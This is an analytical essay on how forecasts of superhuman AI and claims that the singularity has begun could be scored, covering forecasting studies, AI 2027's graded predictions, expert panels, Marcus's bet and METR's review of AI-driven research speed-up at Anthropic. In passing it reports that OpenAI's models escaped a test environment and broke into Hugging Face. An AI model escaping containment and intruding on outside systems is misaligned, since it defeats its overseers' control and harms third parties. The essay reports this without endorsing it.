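The easiest way to score well on forecasts of superhuman AI's arrival has so far been to predict each year that it won't arrive. Setting aside claims that it has already begun, anyone who gave it no chance in every year since 1950 has a perfect record. They would keep that record until the year it arrived, when their forecast would score 1, the worst possible score. The record doesn't demonstrate skill, because someone could have made the same forecasts without knowing anything about AI.

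### How a forecast can escape its date

Nobody can score a forecast without knowing what it predicts. In *How We're Predicting AI*, a study of published forecasts, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) recall that Turing expected machines to pass his test 30 per cent of the time by 2000, which people could check. They contrast this with the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's forecast of an "Omega point" in 2040, because readers have to study his paper to learn what would count as reaching it. They suggest extracting the observable part of each forecast, so that people who disagree about everything else can agree on who was right.

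An argument about AI may support only a very limited claim. The sceptic Bruce Edmonds built on a theorem to show that no intelligence performs better than average in every possible circumstance. Armstrong and Sotala point out that this still allows a program that beats every human in every situation a human will ever meet, although it seems to rule out AI altogether.

A forecaster can also choose a date he won't live to see, but others can still check the forecast after he dies. Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if the Singularity came before 2005 or after 2030. He died in 2024, and the period he gave hasn't ended. If "surprised" means that he gave those years a 90 per cent probability, his Brier score will be 0.01 if the Singularity comes by the end of 2030 and 0.81 if it doesn't.

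Cynics suspect the opposite habit, that people expect a technology that could save them from death to arrive just before they would die. The magazine editor Kevin Kelly named this the Maes–Garreau law in 2007. Pattie Maes of MIT had found that colleagues who predicted that people would copy their minds into computers expected it to happen at about the time they themselves would turn 70. Armstrong and Sotala tested the law on 55 predictions for which they could estimate how long the forecaster would live. They rejected the law because only 12 of the predictions, or 22 per cent, put AI within five years of the forecaster's expected death. Their test does not address a looser version, in which most hopeful forecasts fall within the forecaster's lifetime. But a 30-year-old who expects AI in twenty years would fit that version even if the forecast had nothing to do with a fear of death.

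A forecaster who keeps moving the date can avoid being scored if nobody keeps his earlier predictions. If someone said in 1980, 2000 and 2020 that superhuman AI was twenty years away, its arrival would always be in the future, but a record of his predictions would show that the first two had failed.

A forecaster can honestly keep moving the predicted date back. Someone who thinks superhuman AI has the same chance of arriving every year, about 3.4 per cent, gives it even odds of arriving within twenty years. If it doesn't arrive, they can consistently make the same forecast again. But their view also implies only a one-in-eight chance of sixty years passing without it, so a long wait would still be evidence against that view.

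### Kurzweil's interim predictions

Kurzweil has consistently predicted that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029 and that the singularity will come in 2045. Armstrong and Sotala cite the Turing test prediction as a forecast that needs no rewording. This is generous, because a Turing test could be a five-minute chat or a two-hour interrogation. In 2002, Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet $20,000 on the prediction and settled the terms in written rules, under which each judge interviews each candidate for two hours. Kurzweil has also said that by 2029 an AI will do everything that any human being can do, but he could win the bet with a machine that falls well short of that.

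Some of Kurzweil's intermediate predictions can already be checked. In *The Singularity Is Near* he estimated the capacity of a human brain at 10¹⁶ calculations a second. He expected a supercomputer to match it by 2010 and $1,000 to buy as much by around 2020. Japan's K computer reached that speed in November 2011, about a year later than he expected. His $1,000 prediction was off by a factor of more than 200, since a $700 graphics card in 2020 did about 3 × 10¹³ ordinary arithmetic operations a second. He also expected brain scans to have produced an effective model of the human brain by the mid-2020s, which they haven't.

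Armstrong and Sotala want people to assess such partial predictions, because a good record is some evidence that a forecaster knows his subject. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) includes one of Kurzweil's earlier books among its five case studies. Kurzweil's misses so far count against his reasons more than his date. He thought engineers would reach human-level AI by first understanding the brain. If a language model passes the test in 2029, he will have been right about the year, but that won't confirm the route he described.

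### Ninety-five predictions and a spreadsheet

Armstrong and Sotala used a database of 257 published predictions about AI since the 1950s, of which 95 gave a date. Armstrong converted each of the 95 to a single year for the arrival of human-level AI, using the midpoint of a range or the year to which the forecaster gave a 50 per cent chance. If a forecaster gave a date only for a less capable machine or a superintelligent one, Armstrong used that date, so the dates do not all refer to human-level AI.

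The forecasts often differed by fifty years. The most common prediction was 16 to 25 years ahead, accounting for 21 of the 62 "expert" predictions and 13 of the 33 "non-expert" ones. Fifteen predictions had already failed, and they clustered around similar distances. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise added nothing, and that recent forecasts might well suffer from the same errors as the failed ones. They had expected this because experts do best when they quickly find out whether they were right, which nobody predicting the first human-level machine can do.

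The finding about experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data had no column for whether a forecaster was an expert. The column that Armstrong and Sotala had used recorded how each forecaster arrived at a date, and "expert authority" in it meant roughly that he relied on an expert's intuition instead of a model or an argument. Five people, including Kurzweil and Good, appeared on both sides of the line. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made the error, and Armstrong sorted the forecasts again by the forecaster's field:

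| Forecasters | 10 to 25 years ahead | Over 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups do differ, although Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse". Researchers on general AI may expect it soonest because they know the most about it, or because people who expect it soon choose to work on it. AI Impacts, a research group that studies such forecasts, thinks this self-selection moves the median forecast earlier, but by less than a few decades. It also thinks people are more likely to record short-range predictions, which moves the dates in public statements earlier by less than a decade.

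A 1970s survey of computer scientists shows how much this could matter. The database counts it as a single prediction, but it covered about ten times as many people as the known public predictions from before 1980. Those public predictions gave dates that were too early, while most of the scientists surveyed apparently thought that human-level AI would not arrive by 2014.

The resemblance to failed forecasts is also weaker evidence than it seems. A forecast could have failed by 2012 only if its date had passed, so a 1960 forecast that AI would take sixty years could not be among the fifteen. Any collection of failed forecasts will consist mainly of short-range ones, regardless of how accurate the long-range ones turn out to be.

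### The dates on offer in 2026

Forecasters now define the events they predict precisely enough for their forecasts to be scored, but they predict different events. The AI Futures Project, a small group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming.

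The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a poll in which panel members forecast when most of them will agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. To count as AGI, a system must be on the market and cost no more than five times as much as a human worker. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must also outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful tasks.

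On Metaculus, a website where anyone can forecast, the main question is about a single system that survives a two-hour Turing test against hostile questioners, passes exams in many subjects, writes programs and assembles a model car. AI Impacts has asked AI researchers when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and also when people could build machines that do the same for every occupation. The median dates are:

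| Forecasters | Event | Latest date | Earlier date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Mid-2028 (April 2026) | Late 2029 |
| Eli Lifland, his colleague | Automated coder | Mid-2030 (April 2026) | Early 2032 |
| Metaculus users | General AI system | October 2032 (July 2026) | 2033 (February 2026) |
| Superforecasters on the panel | AGI, if before 2100 | 2047 (spring 2026) | – |
| Experts on the panel | AGI, if before 2100 | 2050 (spring 2026) | – |
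| AI researchers | Every task | 2047 (2023) | 2060 (2022) |
| AI researchers | Every occupation | 2116 (2023) | 2164 (2022) |

The earlier Metaculus date comes from *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026). The scorecard also lists Elon Musk's forecast for the end of 2026, the earliest date on its list.

The last two rows come from the same surveys. Jobs are made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every job, yet in 2023 the forecasts for the two were 69 years apart. So wording alone can produce a large part of the spread in forecasts.

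The panel's dates are also conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median expert gives an 80 per cent chance. On that condition, the median expert gives AGI a 25 per cent chance of arriving by 2039, 50 per cent by 2050 and 75 per cent by 2065. Multiplying these by 0.8 gives overall chances of about 20, 40 and 60 per cent, so the overall chance reaches 50 per cent in the late 2050s rather than in 2050.

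The 2022 tournament asked when Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists, which avoided the need to define AGI by making him the judge. Superforecasters gave a 20.5 per cent chance of this happening by 2050, and experts gave 45.5 per cent. Superforecasters on the 2026 panel give a little over a 40 per cent chance of AGI by the same year, so their forecasts have moved close to the experts' earlier one. The comparison is rough because the questions and the forecasters differ, and no more than 15 experts answered the 2022 question.

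### Grading *AI 2027*

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario with specific dates in which AI takes over programming, and then AI research, during 2027. They included many figures so that people could check them. In AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo compared its predictions for 2025 with what happened.

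In the story, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, rises from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025. The actual best score rose to 74.5 per cent, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI reached a valuation of $500 billion in October, not in June as predicted. Its revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Overall, Lifland and Kokotajlo judged that the measurable parts of the story were coming true at about 65 per cent of the predicted speed.

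That percentage depends on choices made by the people who wrote the story. Seven of the fifteen predictions concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule, so the graders averaged by category to keep those seven from dominating. A simple average of all fifteen would have been 75 per cent. On METR's measure of task length, progress was 1.04 times as fast as one curve from the writers' model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve they had published, which contained an error. A reader also complained that *AI 2027* has companies updating their models "frequently" without saying how often.

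In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate of the pace of progress to between 70 and 90 per cent of the story's pace. It had also dropped some older predictions from the calculation, including those for benchmark scores in mid-2025, so part of the increase may come from leaving out the missed SWE-bench prediction. At 75 per cent of the story's pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027.

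*Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay, also predicted AGI by 2027. The two-year scorecard lists three of the essay's eight major predictions as on track, four as undecided, and one as clearly wrong, which was that open-source models would fade. It also lists in advance the evidence that would reverse each verdict, which makes it harder to grade leniently later.

The AI Futures Project has moved its forecasts in both directions. They moved later during 2025, and in January 2026 the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that Kokotajlo and his co-authors now expected superintelligence in 2034. Lifland had already expected events to move more slowly than the story in *AI 2027*. The model behind it gave December 2028 for a superhuman programmer, but his own median was 2030 because he allowed for things the model might have missed. In April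 2026, he and Kokotajlo brought their dates forward by about a year and a half because programming agents had improved faster than they expected.

Their newest method starts from "uplift", the number of times faster that programmers at AI companies work with AI than without it. It assumes that the gain, uplift minus 1, doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is now 2, that the gain doubles every five months, and that the automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20:

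months to go = 5 × log₂((20 − 1)/(2 − 1)) ≈ 21

That gives May 2028, counting from August 2026. If uplift is only 1.04, which he considers something like a lower bound, the same calculation gives 44 months, or the spring of 2030. People can test the model much sooner, because on his estimates uplift should be 3 by January 2027 and 5 by June.

Measuring uplift is harder. Anthropic's staff put theirs at 1.25 in one survey and 4 in another seven months later, but they may overestimate how much their own product helps. METR found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2 in one study, but it thought people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part, which would make the figures too low. In an earlier randomised trial of early 2025 tools, programmers took longer when they could use AI. People who trust different measurements could therefore grade the same forecast differently.

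The group also forecasts from company revenue and from METR's task lengths, and all three methods give similar dates. This agreement makes Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. It would be stronger evidence if different people had made the estimates for each method. The group concedes that it may have unconsciously favoured the views it already held.

Since August the group's forecasts have been conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible. This makes it clearer what the model covers, but makes the forecasts harder to score. Brendan Halstead, a third member of the group, gives the automated coder a 60 per cent chance of arriving by January 2030. If it hasn't arrived by then and nobody has slowed the work, he scores 0.36. If governments have restricted the work, he can fairly say that the forecast no longer applies, though people may argue about how much restriction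 is enough.

### Too slow and too fast

Forecasters who are not AI enthusiasts have more often expected progress to be slower than it was. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* finds that participants in the 2022 tournament, especially the superforecasters, underestimated AI progress. Language models scored much higher than participants had expected on three standard tests, which covered mathematics, general knowledge and reading. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across all 38 questions that had come due by mid-2025, including those on subjects other than AI.

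The panel of 2026 may be repeating the mistake. In April and May, its experts' median forecast was that by the end of the year the best AI would complete programming tasks of up to 3.4 hours with 80 per cent reliability. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The experts' median date for eight-hour tasks was 2030, but getting from 3.1 hours to 8 takes only about 1.4 doublings. Even if each doubling takes seven months, as it did before mid-2024, that is less than ten months. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes from recent test results that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

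In practice, this forecast could still go unscored. According to Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, the best systems have reached the top of METR's scale because METR has not been able to design hard enough tasks quickly enough.

Forecasts on individual questions have erred in both directions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey whose participants expected the top score on SWE-bench Verified to reach 88 per cent by the end of 2025. The best system got 81. The participants also predicted only about half of the leading AI companies' actual combined revenue. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that a January forecast of how long a programming task AI could complete that year was clearly too low by early March. Another forecast, that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal, was later judged to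 have failed too, but a closer look showed that the case was ambiguous.

### What people conclude from the spread

Critics tend to take the spread of forecasts to mean that nobody knows, and Leroux and Larivée used the advocates' disagreement over the year as an argument against them. Evidence for this reading comes from *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), where about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts comes from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. The vast majority of the forecasts also predict far less progress than the heads of AI companies, who say superintelligence is imminent.

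Advocates point out that the forecast dates have moved earlier. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review published by the career advice group 80,000 Hours, finds that every type of expert has shortened its estimates in recent years. It also concludes that none of the forecasts is especially reliable, so they neither rule in nor rule out AGI in the near future.

The second conclusion is safer, but it supports sceptics less than they may think. Armstrong and Sotala advised readers to greatly increase the uncertainty in any forecast of AI's arrival. A bell curve centred on 2050 with a standard deviation of ten years gives AI about a 2 per cent chance of arriving by 2030. Doubling the standard deviation raises that chance to 16 per cent. An enthusiast who is sure AI will arrive in 2028 would have to give more weight to the 2040s if they followed the same advice.

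Much of the remaining disagreement is about what happens after AI can do the programming. In February 2026 Kokotajlo expected superintelligence about a year after the full automation of coding, and Lifland expected it about two years after. By August, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects AGI decades after that. These forecasts cannot all be right, even allowing for their different definitions.

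Wiblin says the interval might be long because AI could take many years longer to master the messier parts of AI companies' work than to master programming. AI does best at tasks where a computer can check the result, and programming is one of them. As AI takes over programming, it makes up less of what people at these companies do.

Armstrong and Sotala separate forecasts of achievements that need only "grind", meaning money and hard work, from forecasts of those that need "insight". People predict grind fairly well, but insight is hard to predict. For example, nobody can say when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture open since the nineteenth century. Forecasters who extend a trend to human-level AI have to show that it requires no new insight, but many don't try to show this.

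In one case from the last year, the ideas people were waiting for proved unnecessary. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and thought they would need another decade of work. Others said that agents first had to learn continually, as people do. Two months later, after trying newer agents, Karpathy wrote that they were shaking his profession. As far as Wiblin could tell, more data and computing power had been enough, without any progress on continual learning.

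That shows only that grind was enough for programming. If companies hand their programming over to AI by about 2028 and AI still can't do most other office work in 2035, Kokotajlo and Lifland will have been wrong about what automating programming leads to. If AI takes over the other work within two years of the programming, most of the panel's experts will have been wrong by decades.

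## Has the singularity already begun, and what would count against saying so?

Some people in the AI industry say the singularity has already begun. This should be easier to check than a forecast, since the evidence should be visible now, but what counts as evidence depends on what the speaker means by "singularity". The two most prominent people to make the claim, Elon Musk of xAI and Sam Altman of OpenAI, have said little about what they mean by it.

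### What Musk and Altman said

On 23 February 2025, Musk posted on X, "We are on the event horizon of the singularity." According to the Washington Examiner's *Elon Musk's big warning on the AI 'singularity'*, he believes the singularity is the point at which AI surpasses human intelligence. On 10 June, Altman (2025) went further in *The Gentle Singularity*: "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started."

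Musk raised the subject again the next winter because of Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post messages to one another. Ma (2026) reports in *Elon Musk warns a new social network where AI agents talk* that a company director wrote "We're in the singularity" and Musk replied "Yeah." The next day Musk called it "just the very early stages of the singularity" and added that humanity uses much less than a billionth of the Sun's power. The evidence was thin, since people may have written some of the most sensational posts themselves or prompted bots to write them.

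Altman put the claim most plainly in a podcast released on 25 July 2026. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) quotes him as saying "We're now, like, in the singularity" and reports that he expected it to be "hugely positive". Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

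Journalists had to supply the definition of the singularity. ABC News described it as a threshold at which the technology can improve itself. Mint's *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI is now at 'singularity' stage* described it as a stage at which AI overtakes human intelligence and then improves at a rate that people can hardly predict or control. Mint also reports that Altman had predicted AI would surpass people in most fields by 2030, so on Mint's definition he was announcing in 2026 something he had expected by the end of the decade.

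### Taking the horizon literally

The mathematician Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, takes Altman's phrase "event horizon" to mean a point of no return, because nothing comes back across an event horizon. If humanity passed such a point by June 2025, nobody can now stop the process.

Altman doesn't seem to believe that our course is already fixed, as it would be inside a black hole, where every path leads to the centre. The Indian Express' *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism* reports that, in the same podcast, he called this a decisive period in which "the curve can go one way or another". Musk's company, SpaceXAI, doesn't seem to believe it either. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that SpaceXAI, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all supported a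 call by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, for a voluntary worldwide slowdown. Supporting the call would make little sense if no slowdown were possible.

A horizon also blocks the view, which is the part of the metaphor that matters most to Vinge's followers. Yet Altman filled his essay with predictions. He expected 2026 to bring systems that "can figure out novel insights" and thought 2027 might bring robots that do tasks in the real world. He also predicted that in the 2030s intelligence and energy would become wildly abundant, while people would still love their families and swim in lakes.

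The prediction for 2026 has held up well. In September of that year OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and in October it released hundreds more mathematical manuscripts. Klainerman, who is no enthusiast, accepts that many of the results are correct. If Altman was past the horizon when he wrote, he could still predict events at least a year ahead. That counts against the strong event horizon claim, but only a little, because he was predicting the work of an industry he helps run.

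The prediction for 2027 is safer, since "may see the arrival of robots" would survive a year without any. (The Indian Express turned it into a prediction that such robots would be commonplace by 2027, which could easily fail.)

Altman can avoid the contradiction by saying he meant only the point of no return. He would then be making no claim about how much anyone can foresee, but his podcast remark about the curve would become the problem.

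### A frozen model and a missing ladder

Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*, answer Altman with a definition that requires both that a system improve itself repeatedly and that machine intelligence exceed human intelligence. They credit this definition to Vinge's 1993 paper, though Vinge also allowed for a singularity through improved human brains.

Riemer and Peter argue that present systems fail the first part because a language model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed while people use it. The model that broke into Hugging Face was unchanged by the break-in. To make a smarter one, people have to start another training run, with new data and tens of thousands of chips. Riemer and Peter acknowledge that models help by writing code and generating training data, but say that humans begin the process.

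The fixed weights matter less than Riemer and Peter suggest, because Good's machine designs a better machine and need not change itself. A toolmaker can likewise use a lathe to cut the parts of a more accurate lathe without changing the old one. Their point about who begins the process is stronger, and somebody could test it by recording every decision that people make between one model and the next. But they don't say how many human decisions would be too many. If a person only pressed the button that started each training run, humans would still have begun the process.

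No machine could satisfy the second part as they treat it. They say that asking whether a person or an AI is more intelligent "does not compute", because humans and machines can't be ranked on the same scale. If so, nothing a machine does could show that it is more intelligent than us, and half of their case against Altman is as untestable as Ganascia's appeal to consciousness. But they also say that AI is far better than people at some tasks and hopeless at others that any child can do, and people can check those claims one task at a time.

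### Ten tasks

In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the cognitive scientist Marcus complains that none of the executives has defined "singularity", then tries several definitions and finds that the present meets none of them. He argues that technology has not escaped human control, because people could still switch it off, and a person at OpenAI started the test that led to the attack on Hugging Face. People have not merged with machines, which Kurzweil expects to happen, and they can still look ahead.

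Marcus uses ten tasks from a bet to judge whether Good's ultraintelligent machine has arrived. By his count, AI could do at most two of them.

On 30 December 2024, Marcus and Brundage set out the terms of their bet in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, bet that AI would manage at least eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027. If he loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses. If he wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. At those odds, Brundage needs a ten-in-eleven chance of being right to break even.

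Ordinary adults can do four of the tasks, such as following the plot of a new film and knowing when to laugh. Two require an expert: writing a sound legal brief without inventing cases, and producing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description. The remaining four are at the limit of what anybody can do: writing Pulitzer-worthy books, writing Oscar-worthy screenplays, making Nobel-worthy scientific discoveries, and translating mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can verify. A panel of judges acceptable to both men will decide.

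AI could meet every item on this list, which makes it a better test than a ladder that doesn't exist. Some items are matters of taste, but the panel can judge those. Marcus made his count before OpenAI's mathematical announcements in the autumn, so the judges may have to decide whether the Navier–Stokes result is the kind of discovery the bet requires. There are two reasons to doubt that it is. The bet allows roughly $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work for each task. Klainerman reports that OpenAI's result is said to have taken as many as 10,000 agents and many millions of dollars. He also thinks the solution teaches us little about real fluids, and the bet requires a paradigm-shifting discovery.

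The list tests whether machines can do everything that the best people do, not whether an intelligence explosion has started. Good's mechanism needs a machine that is better than people at designing machines, and such a machine might still write bad screenplays and fail to understand a film's jokes. A count of two out of ten therefore refutes the claim that machines now surpass us in everything, but it is compatible with the claim that AI has begun to speed up its own development. The same is true of Marcus's observation that companies are quietly rehiring people whose work they had hoped to give to AI.

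Marcus makes a forecast of his own that could be proved wrong. He doubts that our descendants will pick out any single moment as the singularity, but says that if there is one, it won't come this decade.

### Self-improvement in parts

Klainerman finds that engineers have built pieces of self-improvement. AlphaZero became superhuman at chess and Go by playing against itself, using learning rules that people had fixed. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites its own code and tests the changes, some of which make it better at further rewriting. AlphaEvolve has proposed improvements to algorithms used to train the language model it runs on. In his view, none of these comes close to a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence.

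Klainerman compares the problem to making a living cell from ordinary chemicals. Chemists have produced many of the components, but reactions that work separately can fail when combined. In one experiment on making lipids, the fatty molecules of cell membranes, adding another compound sharply reduced the yield. For AI, he would want to see a system that keeps improving itself without continuing human help and needs only computers, electricity and data.

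A company could try this by sending its researchers home for six months and leaving the machines on. If the models kept improving faster and faster, they would meet his condition. The comparison with the cell is imperfect, though, because half a cell is dead, while a research laboratory in which AI does half the work still runs, with people doing the rest. The human share can shrink a little each year, so the loop may close gradually.

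Klainerman also asks how training could lead a machine to a new framework of ideas. Training reduces a "loss", a number that measures error, and he asks what that number would measure for discovering calculus. Natural selection had no such target either, yet it produced the people who discovered calculus. Klainerman may not find this comparison persuasive, since he holds that the mind does more than process information about the material world.

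A machine could meet this demand too, by inventing a concept that mathematicians then adopt. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, predicts that AI will propose insightful definitions within a few years. Klainerman calls that prediction irresponsible. Judging the value of such definitions might take much longer. Klainerman's own example of a great conceptual advance is Galois's theory of equations, and no journal published Galois's main papers until fourteen years after his death.

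### Two years of progress in one

People can measure how much AI speeds up AI development, even when a model does more than merely help but still needs people. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this speedup, which Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, describes as the point at which AI-assisted research doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement), says the company would then make two years of progress in one. By that point, Anthropic plans to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development.

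For most of 2026, Anthropic did not think the threshold had been crossed. In July it wrote that Claude Opus 5 was "not close to substituting" for its research staff, and its August risk report took the same position on its models in general. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that in September the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 or more.

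Anthropic then let an outside organisation, METR, spend eleven weeks examining internal test scores and interviewing staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November. According to the Indian Express, its main figure was that the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Rodriguez reports that METR's overall estimate was a doubling, and that the true figure could be between 1.3 and 3.

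A company can double its pace without any help from AI, by hiring more people or buying more chips. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it, Rodriguez explains, but could not account for how long it had lasted. METR's best guess was that AI caused about 80 per cent of it. One simple way to work out the part due to AI is:

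speed-up due to AI = 1 + share due to AI × (total speed-up − 1)

A share of 0.8 and a total of 2 give 1.8, slightly short of double. For AI alone to double the pace, the total would have to be 2.25, which is well within METR's range. So the evidence doesn't settle whether Anthropic had crossed the line in October. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Zvi quotes, read the findings and the policy and thought it had. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) describes it as plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

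On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. Zinner quotes the filing, which bases this claim on expected future models and the overall rate of progress "rather than on what we have observed from current models". In the documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, Anthropic says it doesn't consider that model to have met the threshold, though it calls the judgement uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true. It makes sense to warn people early, but such an announcement is partly a forecast, and it will have been wrong if the next few models improve at only 1.3 times the old pace.

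Even a lasting twofold speed-up would not be an intelligence explosion. If an index used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 20, it will keep rising by 20 unless something raises the pace again. The sign of a runaway process would be a speed-up that keeps growing after people stop adding resources. METR found that AI's contribution had grown over time, and saw "some signs" that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. But in October, human researchers were still in control and used AI mainly as an assistant.

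Anthropic's staff reported a much larger effect on their own work. In informal polls, people using the best internal model said that it made them about twelve times as productive, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier. Suppose they were right, and that the company's overall pace doubled as a result. If f is the share of the whole process that AI speeds up twelvefold, then

1 / ((1 − f) + f/12) = 2

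which makes f about 0.55. The other 45 per cent would be a severe bottleneck, because even infinitely productive staff could then raise the pace only 2.2 times. But METR reported no evidence of significant bottlenecks to further progress. Either twelve times as much research produces only about twice as much progress on the index, or people are poor judges of their own productivity. The second is quite likely. In May METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey, because of its small sample, its framing and the known difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions.

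### How far outsiders can check

All these figures come from inside one company, which has commercial reasons to look fast and also reasons to look safe. METR is independent, but Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Zvi notes that Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the removals make METR's work harder to check, but argues that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster.

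The benchmark trend is easier to check than its cause. Anyone can test the models that Anthropic sells, but according to Zvi, results from those models alone could also mean that abilities jumped once, with the first Mythos model, and otherwise improved at the old rate. The estimate of 1.9 depends on unreleased models, which outsiders can test if Anthropic releases them. The share due to AI will remain METR's judgement unless somebody publishes the evidence behind it.

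Walsh's warning about scales applies here too, though less strongly than usual. A different index could make a gradual acceleration disappear, but could not so easily remove a sudden bend like the one Rodriguez describes in October 2025, because any smooth change of scale stretches the line equally just before and just after the bend.

The findings changed the minds of people whose views were definite enough for an observation to contradict. Zvi writes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

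### What would show that it has not begun

"The singularity has begun" can therefore mean at least seven things, and different observations would refute them:

| What "it has begun" means | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| Nobody can stop AI development any more | Companies or governments stop it, and it stays stopped |
| Nobody can see ahead any more | One-year forecasts made since June 2025 prove as accurate as earlier ones |
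| Machines surpass people at every intellectual task | A single task at which people still do better |
| People are merging with AI and becoming far more intelligent | Brain implants that do no more than restore lost abilities |
| AI improves itself without human help | Progress stops when the researchers do |
| AI has doubled the pace of its own development | The pace falls back, or proves to have another cause |
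| The first stage of a gradual change is under way | Nothing, unless the speaker adds a rate or a date |

If Marcus is even roughly right about his ten tasks, present evidence refutes the third meaning. It also counts heavily against the fourth. When Musk wrote about the event horizon, his company Neuralink had put implants in three paralysed patients, who used them to control a phone and a computer. METR's findings count against the fifth meaning, but the sixth may well be true.

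The last meaning best fits what Musk and Altman say. Altman writes that "the singularity happens bit by bit", and that the curve of progress always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. That is true of every point on an exponential curve. If a quantity doubles every ten years, it will be eight times as large in thirty years, whichever year one starts from. Someone on the same curve in 1925 could therefore have made the same announcement.

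Musk's "very early stages" also have no set end. Humanity uses about one part in 20 trillion of the Sun's power. If consumption grows by 2 per cent a year, it will take about 500 years to reach even the billionth he mentioned.

The claim that the first stage of a singularity is under way implies that a singularity will come some day and that the present is leading to it. Because the claim sets no deadline, no amount of waiting can refute it. If AI stalls for ten years, a believer can call it a pause. If life goes on much as before, a believer can cite Altman's explanation that "wonders become routine". Altman could make the claim testable by giving a date for something he imagines in his own essay, AI doing a decade's worth of research in a year.
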